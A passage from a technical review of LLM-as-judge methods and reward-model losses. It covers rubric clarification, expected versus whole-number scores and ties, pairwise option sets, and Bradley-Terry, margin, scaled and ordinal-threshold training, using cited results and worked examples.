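As a control, the editor rewrote the same number of clauses chosen at random from those the software hadn't selected. The table shows how the targeted edits changed agreement from the original rubric, with 95% intervals in brackets. Agreement among judges is Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with people is a rank correlation for the summaries and chatbot replies, and an F1 score for the medical conversations.

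| Responses | Agreement among judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Chatbot replies (USR) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On the summaries, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646, which was 0.074 higher than with the control edits. The increase therefore came from rewriting the disputed clauses, since rewriting other clauses had little effect. The judges' agreement with human experts didn't improve. After correction for multiple tests, none of the changes on the other two datasets was statistically significant. The medical test was also weak because the edits affected only 15% of the items.

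Han and Kim explain that the editor has no information about which interpretation the human raters used, so it can specify a different one clearly enough for all the judges to follow. On the summaries, agreement with people was slightly higher after the control edits than after the targeted ones (0.516 against 0.494), though that difference could be chance. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, which may have made its wording especially easy for them to apply consistently.

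*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also separates agreement among judges from agreement between judges and people. According to Han and Kim, it shows that judges can agree with one another as much as people do while agreeing much less with people. Disagreement among judges is still useful for finding unclear clauses. Han and Kim recommend using a small set of human scores or the original instructions to raters to settle what those clauses mean.

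Their checks also revealed a wording problem that a developer can fix without human scores. One medical criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response consisting of questions failed this criterion, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. A developer could avoid the double negative by asking whether the response requests more information and having the software reverse the answer.

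### Predicting the verdict from the rubric

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained classifiers to predict a judge's yes-or-no verdicts from the rubric text alone, without the responses. The classifiers did better than chance on medical conversations and research questions, and some of their scores on standard measures were above 0.8.

This doesn't show that the judge ignored the responses. Even a perfect judge would be partly predictable from the rubric, because responses meet "names the correct drug and dose" less often than "answers in English". Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two more tests with the same judge, Qwen2.5-7B.

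In the first test, a model other than the judge wrote one response that met a criterion and one that broke it. The judge's verdict changed in the right direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second test, the response stayed the same and the criterion was reversed. The verdict should have changed every time, but it changed for 16.8% of responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama.

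A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the test responses and the reversed criteria. Bagaria and colleagues checked their quality by hand, but some pairs may still not have had opposite meanings. Reversing a criterion also tends to add a "not", which confused even the newer judges in Han and Kim's check. So the low rates are only weak evidence that current judges rely on cues in the rubric, and Bagaria and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause. A developer can run the first test on any rubric by writing one clear pass and one clear failure for each criterion and checking that the judge tells them apart.

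### Fixing the rubric's interpretation with RULERS

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, present RULERS, a system that fixes one interpretation of a rubric before scoring begins. It has three stages:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist with score descriptions and rules about evidence. The software then locks this version and uses it for every response.
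2. The judge marks each item on the checklist 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence from the response. The software checks the evidence against the text where it can.
3. A regression fitted to 200 human-scored examples turns the results into a score. A further adjustment matches the distribution of scores to the human one.

The second stage adds up the marks and divides by the highest possible total. If a quality has four items with marks of 2, 1, 2 and 0, the result is 5/8 = 0.625, which the system converts to the scale for that quality.

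Calibration to human scores could improve any judge, so Hong and colleagues also applied it to scores from an ordinary prompt. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. This is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it penalises large errors more than small ones.

| Task | Ordinary prompt | Ordinary prompt, calibrated | RULERS |
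|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| English learners' essays | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Text written from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

Calibration alone accounts for about a third of the improvement on the essays and slightly more than half on the other two tasks. The rest may come from locking the rubric or from giving the regression more information, since RULERS supplies it with several scores for each response and the ordinary prompt supplies only one.

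Removing the locking stage lowered agreement on all four tasks. On the argumentative essays, for example, agreement fell from 0.708 to 0.677, but the standard error of the lower figure was 0.045, so the drop could be noise. Removing the evidence stage had similarly small effects. The results therefore support the whole system more strongly than they support either of these stages.

RULERS also needs enough human scores. With 100 examples instead of 200, it did worse on summaries than the calibrated ordinary prompt (0.339 against 0.374). Hong and colleagues warn that a vague rubric may stay vague after locking. The system would then apply one interpretation consistently, with no guarantee that it is the one the rubric's author intended.

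### Rewriting a vague level 3

Suppose level 3 of the scale for the guessing principle is described only as "The response partly follows the principle," while the other levels keep their earlier descriptions. A level 5 response marks every guess, a level 4 response sounds too firm on a minor detail, a level 2 response states a guess flatly on the main point but hedges elsewhere, and a level 1 response doesn't hedge at all.

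A clearer level 3 might read "The response gives a general warning but doesn't show which claims are guesses." The author could also tell the judge to return "not scored" when a response makes no factual claim, or when the judge can't tell whether a claim is a guess.

The table gives the scores under both versions for five answers about how many megafauna species died out. The figures 127 and 38 in the first three answers are assumed to be guesses. The scores follow from the wording of the levels and are not results from a judge.

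| Answer | Vague level 3 | Rewritten rubric |
|---|---|---|
| "Perhaps 100 to 150 species. Exactly 38 of them lived in Australia." | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| "Some of this may be wrong, but 127 species died out, 38 of them in Australia." | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| "127 species died out. Hunting may have been the cause." | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| "I can't give a reliable number." | 3 or 5 | Not scored |
| "A survey of fossil sites counted 127 species." (The judge can't check the survey.) | 1, 3 or 5 | Not scored |

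With the vague wording, a judge could reasonably give all five answers a 3. The rewritten rubric separates the first three answers and removes the other two from the average.

Some of these changes are decisions about the principle itself. OpenAI's ranking puts giving no answer in the middle, so an author following it would give the fourth answer a 3 and write that into the rubric. People may also disagree about the second and third answers, because a blanket warning can seem no better than a flat guess. The new wording would probably make judges agree on the order, but Han and Kim's results suggest the judges could all agree on an order that people reject. The author should have several people score answers of both kinds before settling the wording.

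## Whole-number scores, average scores and ties

A judge that writes one whole number has only a few scores to choose from, however well the rubric describes them. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to grade news summaries and chatbot replies. On some tasks the judges gave mostly one score, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and they wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Texts of different quality therefore often got the same score. To address this, the paper used the expected score, calculated from the token probabilities, and several later papers adopted the method.

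On the SummEval summaries, the expected score raised GPT-3.5's average Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.346 to 0.401, and GPT-4's from 0.502 to 0.514. But GPT-4's Kendall correlation fell from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu, Iter and colleagues blame the way Kendall's measure treats ties. In its usual form, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{N_J \, N_H}}$$

where $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of pairs that the judge puts in the right and wrong order, and $N_J$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of pairs that the judge and the people don't tie. Suppose people rank 16 summaries without ties, which gives 120 pairs. A judge's expected scores order 84 pairs correctly and 36 wrongly, so $\tau$ is 48/120 = 0.40. Its whole-number scores tie 60 of the pairs, and order 48 of the rest correctly and 12 wrongly. Now $\tau$ is $36/\sqrt{60 \times 120}$ = 0.42, although the judge has stopped ordering 36 pairs that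 it had right. A fair comparison needs a measure that charges for ties.

### The likeliest level against the expected score

Wang and colleagues used such a measure. Their judges scored pairs of responses in which people had already picked the better one, and earned a full point for scoring that response higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong order. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered four judges, three prompt formats and five sets of pairs, each with and without reasoning. The table covers the format in which judges scored each response alone from 1 to 9. The first figure is the accuracy after brief written reasoning, and the second is the accuracy without it.

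| Judge | RewardBench, likeliest | RewardBench, expected | MT-Bench, likeliest | MT-Bench, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1%, 84.0% | 87.4%, 88.0% | 81.9%, 80.5% | 83.6%, 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6%, 72.2% | 72.7%, 79.3% | 74.9%, 71.9% | 78.7%, 81.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4%, 62.7% | 63.8%, 72.1% | 59.5%, 66.2% | 62.6%, 74.0% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3%, 66.0% | 64.6%, 75.2% | 72.5%, 73.5% | 72.1%, 81.6% |

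Ties explain nearly all of the accuracy gap between the expected score and the most likely score. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the expected score picked the better response in 72% of those pairs. A tie earns half a point, so using the expected score on the tied pairs adds 3.7 percentage points to accuracy, out of an actual gap of 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 points out of a gap of 7.1.

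The expected score helps only if the judge's slight preferences are usually right. A judge that is wrong more often than right does better by calling a tie. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, the most likely level did better than the expected score in 13 of 24 comparisons. When Mistral chose the better of two responses to these questions without reasoning first, using the expected score lowered its accuracy from 46.2% to 36.3%.

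An average can also hide a small chance of a serious fault. Suppose a judge is certain that one response deserves a 7, and gives another a 75% chance of a 9 and a 25% chance of a 1, perhaps because it suspects an invented figure. Both have an expected score of 7. Wang and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty for the downside:

$$E(X) - \sqrt{E\big[\max(E(X)-X,\,0)^2\big]}$$

The first response still scores 7, while the second loses $\sqrt{0.25 \times 6^2} = 3$ and drops to 4. On RewardBench, this deduction raised accuracy by only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama. It may help more with principles where one bad failure outweighs many good answers, but nobody seems to have tested that.

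### Why reasoning narrows the spread

On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probability distribution over the nine levels averaged 0.8 levels without reasoning and 0.3 with it. Llama's fell from 0.8 to 0.5 when it reasoned.

When a judge reasons before scoring, its reasoning has largely determined the score by the time it writes one, as with Anthropic's reasoned comparison labels. The expected score is then close to the most likely level, so it breaks few ties. On RewardBench, removing the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the expected score, but by only 1.4 points with the most likely level.

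Reasoning narrowed the probability distribution for a single response's score, but it spread out the written scores of different responses, so they tied less often. Ties fell from 17% to 13% of pairs for GPT-4o, and from 35% to 27% for Llama. A developer who can see only the written score may therefore still gain from reasoning, as GPT-4o did on both benchmarks.

The evidence against reasoning also comes mostly from small judges. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's expected score was only 0.6 points better on RewardBench and slightly worse on MT-Bench. But small judges often depended on reasoning when they had to name the better of two responses. Without it, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues tried one short reasoning prompt per format, which is far from what current reasoning models do.

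### From 9 levels to 99

A scale with more levels might produce fewer ties. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 99 levels, and the table shows how often two responses on RewardBench tied when the model scored them without reasoning.

| Score used | GPT-4o, 9 levels | GPT-4o, 99 levels | Llama-3.1-8B, 9 levels | Llama-3.1-8B, 99 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest level | 17% | 20% | 35% | 24% |
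| Median level | 17% | 9% | 29% | 11% |
| Expected score, rounded to a whole level | 16% | 3% | 26% | 7% |

GPT-4o's most likely levels tied about as often on the longer scale as on the shorter one, because the model didn't use most of the longer scale. On MT-Bench, after reasoning, it gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 0.036 each, compared with 0.002 for each of the numbers next to them. The 19 multiples of 5 between 1 and 99 therefore held about two-thirds of the probability.

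Here is how two responses can tie on such a scale.

| | 75 | 80 | 85 | Likeliest | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 80 | 80.75 |
| Response B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 80 | 79.25 |

The most likely level is 80 for both responses, but their expected scores differ by 1.5 and round to 81 and 79, so the responses don't tie on the 99-level scale. If the 99 levels were merged into nine equal blocks, 79 and 81 would fall in the same block and the responses would tie again. The finer scale helps here because the averages remain different after rounding, not because the judge has made a finer distinction.

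Accuracy followed the same pattern. Moving to 99 levels raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's rounded averages from 85.2% to 86.5% but lowered that of its most likely levels from 84.0% to 81.7%. Accuracy with the unrounded expected score fell from 88.0% to 86.7% for GPT-4o and stayed at 79.3% for Llama, so a developer who can calculate expected scores has little reason to offer 99 levels.

Adding levels to a scale can also turn ties into mistakes. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judges score 5,000 pairs of responses on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10, and compared the scores with GPT-4's preferences. Ties were less common on the longer scale for every judge. For Llama 70B they fell from 42.5% to 27.1% of pairs, while correct orderings rose by 11.1 points and wrong ones by 4.3. For InternLM2.5 20B they fell from 69.0%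 to 33.8%, but correct orderings rose by 17.4 points and wrong ones by 17.8, about what breaking those ties at random would produce.

A stronger judge, GPT-5, showed the same pattern. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had it score responses to 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 distinct scores, roughly the number of multiples of 5 in that range, and 66.5% of pairs tied. Choosing the best of four responses by GPT-5's scores, with ties broken at random, gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that choosing by the dataset's reference scores would have given. Those reference scores may not match what people would prefer.

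### Two, three or five options in a comparison

Pairwise judging avoids accidental ties, but researchers must still decide whether to allow deliberate ones. Wang and colleagues compared three sets of options. The first let the judge choose only A or B as better, the second also let it call them equal, and the third had five options that separated "slightly better" from "significantly better". They ran each comparison in both orders, averaged the probabilities and calculated the expected score.

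| Judge | RewardBench: 2, 3, 5 options | MT-Bench: 2, 3, 5 options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 90.5%, 90.4%, 89.5% | 85.9%, 85.4%, 85.8% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 88.6%, 88.9%, 88.8% | 87.3%, 86.6%, 84.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no reasoning | 68.6%, 66.3%, 58.5% | 76.5%, 70.8%, 64.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 74.2%, 73.2%, 70.0% | 80.0%, 78.1%, 77.1% |

Two options worked best overall, clearly for Llama and barely for GPT-4o. But every pair in this test had a winner, so "equal" could never be the right answer. Wang and colleagues also measured squared error on all 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons, including those where people disagreed or called a tie. On that measure, GPT-4o without reasoning did better with more options, with an error of 0.101 for two, 0.097 for three and 0.087 for five. A middle option may therefore reduce accuracy on clear cases and still describe close ones better.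 Llama's error was still lowest with two options.

How the developer combines the results from the two orders can matter more than the number of options. Suppose a judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The written verdicts conflict, so the usual rule is to record a tie, but the average probability of 0.65 favours A. With three options and reasoning, averaging the probabilities before picking a verdict raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. GPT-4o, whose verdicts conflicted less, gained only 0.3 points.

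Judges may rarely call a tie even when they have the option. Landesberg gave GPT-5 the choices A, B and "TIE" on 7,000 pairs, and it called a tie on 3.9% of them, whereas its separate 0–100 scores tied on 59.8%. In 3,662 of the pairs, its scores had tied although the reference scores favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared the responses in these pairs directly, it nearly always chose a side and was right 78.5% of the time, so direct comparison picked up many differences that the scores missed. But when Landesberg had judges compare all four responses to a prompt with each other and took token use into account, pairwise judging did worse than separate scores, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

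### Scores from a model's internal signals

Girrbach and colleagues compared ordinary written scores with three ways of getting a finer-grained score from the model. The first is the expected score, and the second is the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether the response is good. Both use token probabilities. The third is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (its internal numerical values) just before the model writes its rating. Training a probe requires pairs of responses in which one is known to be better.

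The table shows average accuracy on ten sets of pairs. Written scores are from 1 to 10, with ties broken at random.

| Judge | Written score | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

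The expected score added four to six points for three judges and failed for the other two. Prometheus, a model trained for judging, didn't follow prompts for a bare rating or a bare "yes" or "no". Qwen3 14B gave usable written scores, but its probabilities over the ten levels were misleading. Its probe did well, so the model contained information that the probabilities captured poorly. A developer should check expected scores against a few human preferences before relying on them.

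Expected scores improved the ordering of responses more than they improved agreement with known ratings. Their average correlation with human and GPT-4 ratings was 0.59 for Phi-4, 0.60 for Llama and 0.64 for Selene, all within 0.01 of the correlations for written scores. The probability of "yes" had a lower correlation, 0.52 or 0.53, because it was usually close to 0 or 1.

### When the probabilities are hidden or incomplete

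Some services don't return token probabilities, and others return only those of the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for five levels but not always for 99. When GPT-4o scored on 99 levels without reasoning, the returned score tokens accounted for only 88% of the probability on RewardBench, so its results on that scale come from incomplete distributions. Some models also split a score such as 85 into several tokens, so the developer has to read the probabilities of the second digit separately after each possible first digit.

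Written reasoning makes the score harder to find, because the text may contain other numbers, as in "Step 2" or "5 charts". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that grade answers about images, describes software that looks first for the word "Score:", then for a digit near "score" or "rating", and finally for the last valid digit in the text. Putting the score in a fixed format at the end of the response avoids most of this trouble.

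Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, give some idea of how much agreement with human scores is lost when judges' probabilities are hidden. They trained a small program to combine the scores of six small judges and varied its inputs. Its average rank correlation with human scores was 0.263 with only each judge's most likely level, 0.310 with only the expected scores, and 0.367 with both. Adding other summaries of the probabilities raised it only to 0.378, so most of the benefit of the probabilities came from the expected score.

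The judge can instead write out its probabilities. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B gives the probability that each response wins and the probability of a tie, and the study counts a tie as half a win. Probabilities of 0.5 for a win, 0.3 for a tie and 0.2 for a loss give a score of 0.65. Stated probabilities can be better calibrated than token probabilities. In Landesberg's comparison, their average calibration error was 0.12, against 0.27 for token probabilities.

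### Averaging repeated scores

The other substitute is to sample several scores and average them. G-EVAL averaged 20 samples per text, because GPT-4 didn't expose its probabilities at the time. The average of 20 whole numbers on a five-level scale moves in steps of 0.05, so ties become rare.

Averaging sampled scores introduces sampling noise. In the 99-level example, response A's expected score is 1.5 higher than response B's. With five samples each, A would have the higher average only about two-thirds of the time, and with 20 samples each, about 88% of the time. Reading the probabilities once gives the same answer without the noise.

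Averaging repeated samples also helps only if the scores vary from run to run, although that variation makes any single score less reliable. Xu and colleagues found almost no gain from repeating a prompt with nearly deterministic judges. Girrbach and colleagues sampled ten scores per response and found that individual scores matched the judge's most common one 70% to 80% of the time for the steadiest judges and 40% to 50% for the least steady.

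For a judge that reasons, averaging scores over several runs also captures some of the uncertainty that is lost in a single run, as in Anthropic's test with five attempts. *J1* (2025) tested this with Llama models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before judging. On questions with checkable answers, training alone reduced ties between separately scored responses from 25.1% to 9.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Averaging reduced ties further and raised accuracy for both that model and a 70-billion-parameter one.

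When the J1 models compared two responses directly, combining 32 runs raised overall accuracy from 59.8% to 61.3% for the smaller model and from 69.6% to 70.4% for the larger, which are small gains for 32 times the computation. Wang and colleagues didn't test averages over many reasoned runs, and no published study seems to compare such an average with an expected score taken without reasoning for a current reasoning model. Until one does, a developer who can't see the judge's probabilities could start with a handful of runs on pairs that people have already ranked, and add more only while accuracy keeps rising.

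## Reward models trained on graded labels

How much a reward model learns from a grade given by a judge model or a person depends on the label's format and on the loss, the function that training minimizes. Most of the evidence comes from human labels, so it is more informative about label formats than about the wording of a judge's rubric.

### Ratings and preferences

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number $r$. If each response has a rating $s$ from 1 to 5, the usual loss is the squared error:

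$$L = (r - s)^2$$

When a reward model is trained with squared error, a response rated 4 that gets a reward of 2.5 has a loss of 2.25. If some raters give a kind of response a 4 and others a 5, the average loss is lowest when the reward equals their average rating. Rewards therefore stay on the rating scale, so a developer can set a pass mark. Squared error also treats the step from 1 to 2 as the same size as the step from 4 to 5, whether or not the anchors justify that.

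For preferences, the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It sets the probability that response A beats response B at $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the loss for Constitutional AI's soft labels. If $r_c$ is the reward of the preferred response and $r_l$ that of the other, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_c - r_l)$$

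Only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt matters, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to that prompt changes nothing. In one such model, test responses had rewards between −33.5 and 2.7, and a response at −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse, so a pass mark on those scores would be meaningless.

A preference label also doesn't record how much better the winner was. Suppose a rater finds "perhaps 100 to 150 species" slightly better than "over 100, I think", and much better than a flat "127 species". Both preference labels record only that the first response won. If the reward model currently puts a gap of 1 between the responses in each pair, the loss is 0.31 both times, and training pushes equally hard to widen both gaps. A large dataset only partly makes up for this, because the model has to learn the size of each difference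 from raters' disagreements, when raters could have stated it directly.

### Three ways to keep the strength of a preference

Developers have changed the Bradley-Terry loss in several ways to use labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". Let $m$ be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

Meta's Llama 2 project subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap $r_c - r_l$, which gives $-\ln \sigma(r_c - r_l - m)$. The loss stays fairly high until the gap is wider than the margin. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) instead multiplied the loss by the strength $m$, giving $-m \ln \sigma(r_c - r_l)$. This has the same effect as putting a "much better" pair into the training data three times.

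| Reward gap | Label | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Slightly better | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Much better | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | Slightly better | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 | Slightly better | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| −3 | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

Wang and colleagues object that the margin loss is 2.13 for a "much better" pair with a score gap of 1, even though the model ranks the pair correctly. Scaling the loss by preference strength instead keeps it below 1 for that pair and penalizes confident mistakes about clear cases most heavily. It also gives less weight to slight preferences, which raters most often get wrong.

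Apple's soft-label method turns each preference strength into a probability, for example 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four strengths. The loss is lowest at reward gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. Constitutional AI used the same kind of loss but took the probabilities from its judge. In Apple's method, a developer picks them by hand, as with the margins and weights, and nothing in the data shows whether "much better" should count three times as much as "slightly better" or ten times.

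### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, wanted to know whether ratings or preferences train better reward models. Datasets usually have only one kind of label, so they collected both for the same pairs of responses. Paid raters scored each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better response and marked their preference as one of three strengths. They could reject both responses as invalid, but they couldn't call them equal, because Wang and colleagues wanted to stop raters from avoiding a choice.

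The guidelines defined each strength. "Slightly better" was for minor differences or matters of taste between equally correct responses, and "much better" was for cases such as one correct answer and one wrong one. When a question had no definite answer, raters also had to prefer the response that expressed uncertainty, which resembles the principle about guessing.

Even with these definitions, the three to five raters for each pair agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar labels and rounded the result, then dropped the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement. They also dropped the 22% whose average rounded to 0, leaving 7,118 pairs. Kappa rose to 0.878, though discarding disagreements was bound to raise it.

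The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. But when the ratings were equal, raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs. Subtracting one rating from the other would have missed those preferences.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for reward models built from Llama-3.1-70B. The models in the lower rows were trained first on helpfulness ratings and then on pairs.

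| Labels | Loss for pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on five qualities | none | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness ratings | none | 93.0% |
| Preferences | Plain | 91.5% |
| Preferences | Margin | 91.5% |
| Preferences | Scaled | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences | Plain | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences | Margin | 93.0% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences | Scaled | 93.7% |
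| Helpfulness ratings, then ratings converted to pairs | Scaled | 92.9% |

The best model trained only on ratings and the best one trained only on preferences score almost the same on RewardBench, at 93.0% and 92.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the label. I would put little weight on any gap below one percentage point. Wang and colleagues chose learning rates and checkpoints by their RewardBench scores, which inflates all the results, and with 2,985 test pairs the standard error of a single score is about half a point.

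Further training on preferences raised the accuracy of a reward model already trained on helpfulness ratings from 93.0% to 93.7%, while further training on the same ratings converted into pairs gave 92.9%. The difference was larger when a policy was trained directly on the pairs with direct preference optimisation. The policy trained on real preferences scored 40.4% on the AlpacaEval benchmark and the one trained on converted ratings scored 32.6%, with standard errors of about 1.5 points. Using the strength of preference made no clear difference on this benchmark (40.4% for the plain loss, 41.1% for margin and 41.0% for scaled).

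Converted ratings from a language model could lose even more, because so many tie. In the test by Girrbach and colleagues, even Llama 70B scored the preferred response strictly higher in only 50.1% of pairs on the 1–5 scale. A developer who wants preference labels should probably have the judge compare responses directly.

When ratings are the only data available, it helps to compare only ratings from the same person. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated hypotheses from 1 to 9. They formed pairs only within each scientist's own ratings, so a harsh rater and a generous one could produce the same labels, and they set each pair's margin in proportion to the rating gap. Their biology reward model predicted which hypothesis a scientist would find more novel 69% of the time, while the best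 existing reward models they tried were near chance. Prompted judges also did poorly, partly because their scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adopted the scaled loss for its conventional reward models and added models that write a critique before giving a score. The critique approach failed when training started from an ordinary Llama model and worked only when it started from a reasoning model.

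*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) questions the Bradley-Terry loss. On HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, classifiers that predict whether each response was a preferred one generally beat Bradley-Terry models. Comparing responses to different prompts also worked better than comparing responses to the same prompt. Comparing across prompts would help put all rewards on a common scale. These experiments judged quality with another reward model, not with people.

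### Learning where "slightly better" ends

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced the hand-picked margins and weights with thresholds that the model learns along with the rewards. It uses ordinal regression, a statistical method for answers that have an order but no fixed spacing.

The labels run from −3 to +3, with positive numbers in favour of response A. Six thresholds divide the possible reward gaps into seven ranges, one for each label. If the gap is $s = r_A - r_B$, and a label's range runs from $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ to $\zeta_{\text{high}}$, the probability of that label is

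$$P(\text{label}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - s)$$

The bottom range starts at minus infinity and the top one ends at infinity. The loss is $-\ln P$ for the label the raters gave. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that the thresholds are −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, and the reward gap is 2.

| Label | Range of gaps | Probability | Loss if raters gave this label |
|---|---|---|---|
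| +3, A much better | above 5 | 0.047 | 3.05 |
| +2, A better | 3 to 5 | 0.222 | 1.51 |
| +1, A slightly better | 1 to 3 | 0.462 | 0.77 |
| 0 | −1 to 1 | 0.222 | 1.51 |
| −1, B slightly better | −3 to −1 | 0.041 | 3.20 |
| −2, B better | −5 to −3 | 0.006 | 5.15 |
| −3, B much better | below −5 | 0.001 | 7.00 |

When A's reward is 2 higher than B's, the plain Bradley-Terry loss is 0.13 for all three labels in favour of A. With thresholds, the loss for "much better" is 3.05 at this gap, and training widens the gap. The loss for "slightly better" is lowest at a gap of 2. If the gap grew to 6, that loss would rise to 3.20 and training would narrow the gap. The plain, margin and scaled losses never narrow the gap when the preferred response already has the higher reward.

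Once every gap is in its correct range, doubling all the rewards and thresholds lowers the loss, however large they already are. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large thresholds to keep both from growing without limit. Without the penalty, the thresholds kept growing throughout training.

They tried two versions of the thresholds. The symmetric version learns three and mirrors them, so "A much better" and "B much better" start equally far from 0. The asymmetric version learns all six separately, which would suit raters who are quicker to use strong labels in one direction. They also tried an all-threshold loss, which adds a penalty for each threshold on the wrong side of the gap. Its published formula seems to contain a mistake, because it gives the labels 0 and +1 the same target range. If the training code has the same mistake, the results below understate how well that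 loss works.

### Results on two datasets and two benchmarks

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three small language models on HelpSteer2 and its successor, HelpSteer3. They tested the reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle errors and differences in style. Both benchmarks measure only how often the better response gets the higher reward, given here as a percentage.

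| Dataset and model | Benchmark | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Symmetric | Asymmetric | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3.1-8B | RM-Bench | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| | RewardBench | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral-7B | RM-Bench | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | 64.7 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| | RewardBench | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
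| HelpSteer2, Zephyr-7B | RM-Bench | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| | RewardBench | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama-3.1-8B | RM-Bench | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 66.6 | 64.8 |
| | RewardBench | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral-7B | RM-Bench | 62.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 56.5 |
| | RewardBench | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
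| HelpSteer3, Zephyr-7B | RM-Bench | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 61.5 | 56.3 | 55.3 |
| | RewardBench | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| Average | | 69.1 | 69.4 | 66.8 | 71.1 | 67.6 | 68.0 |

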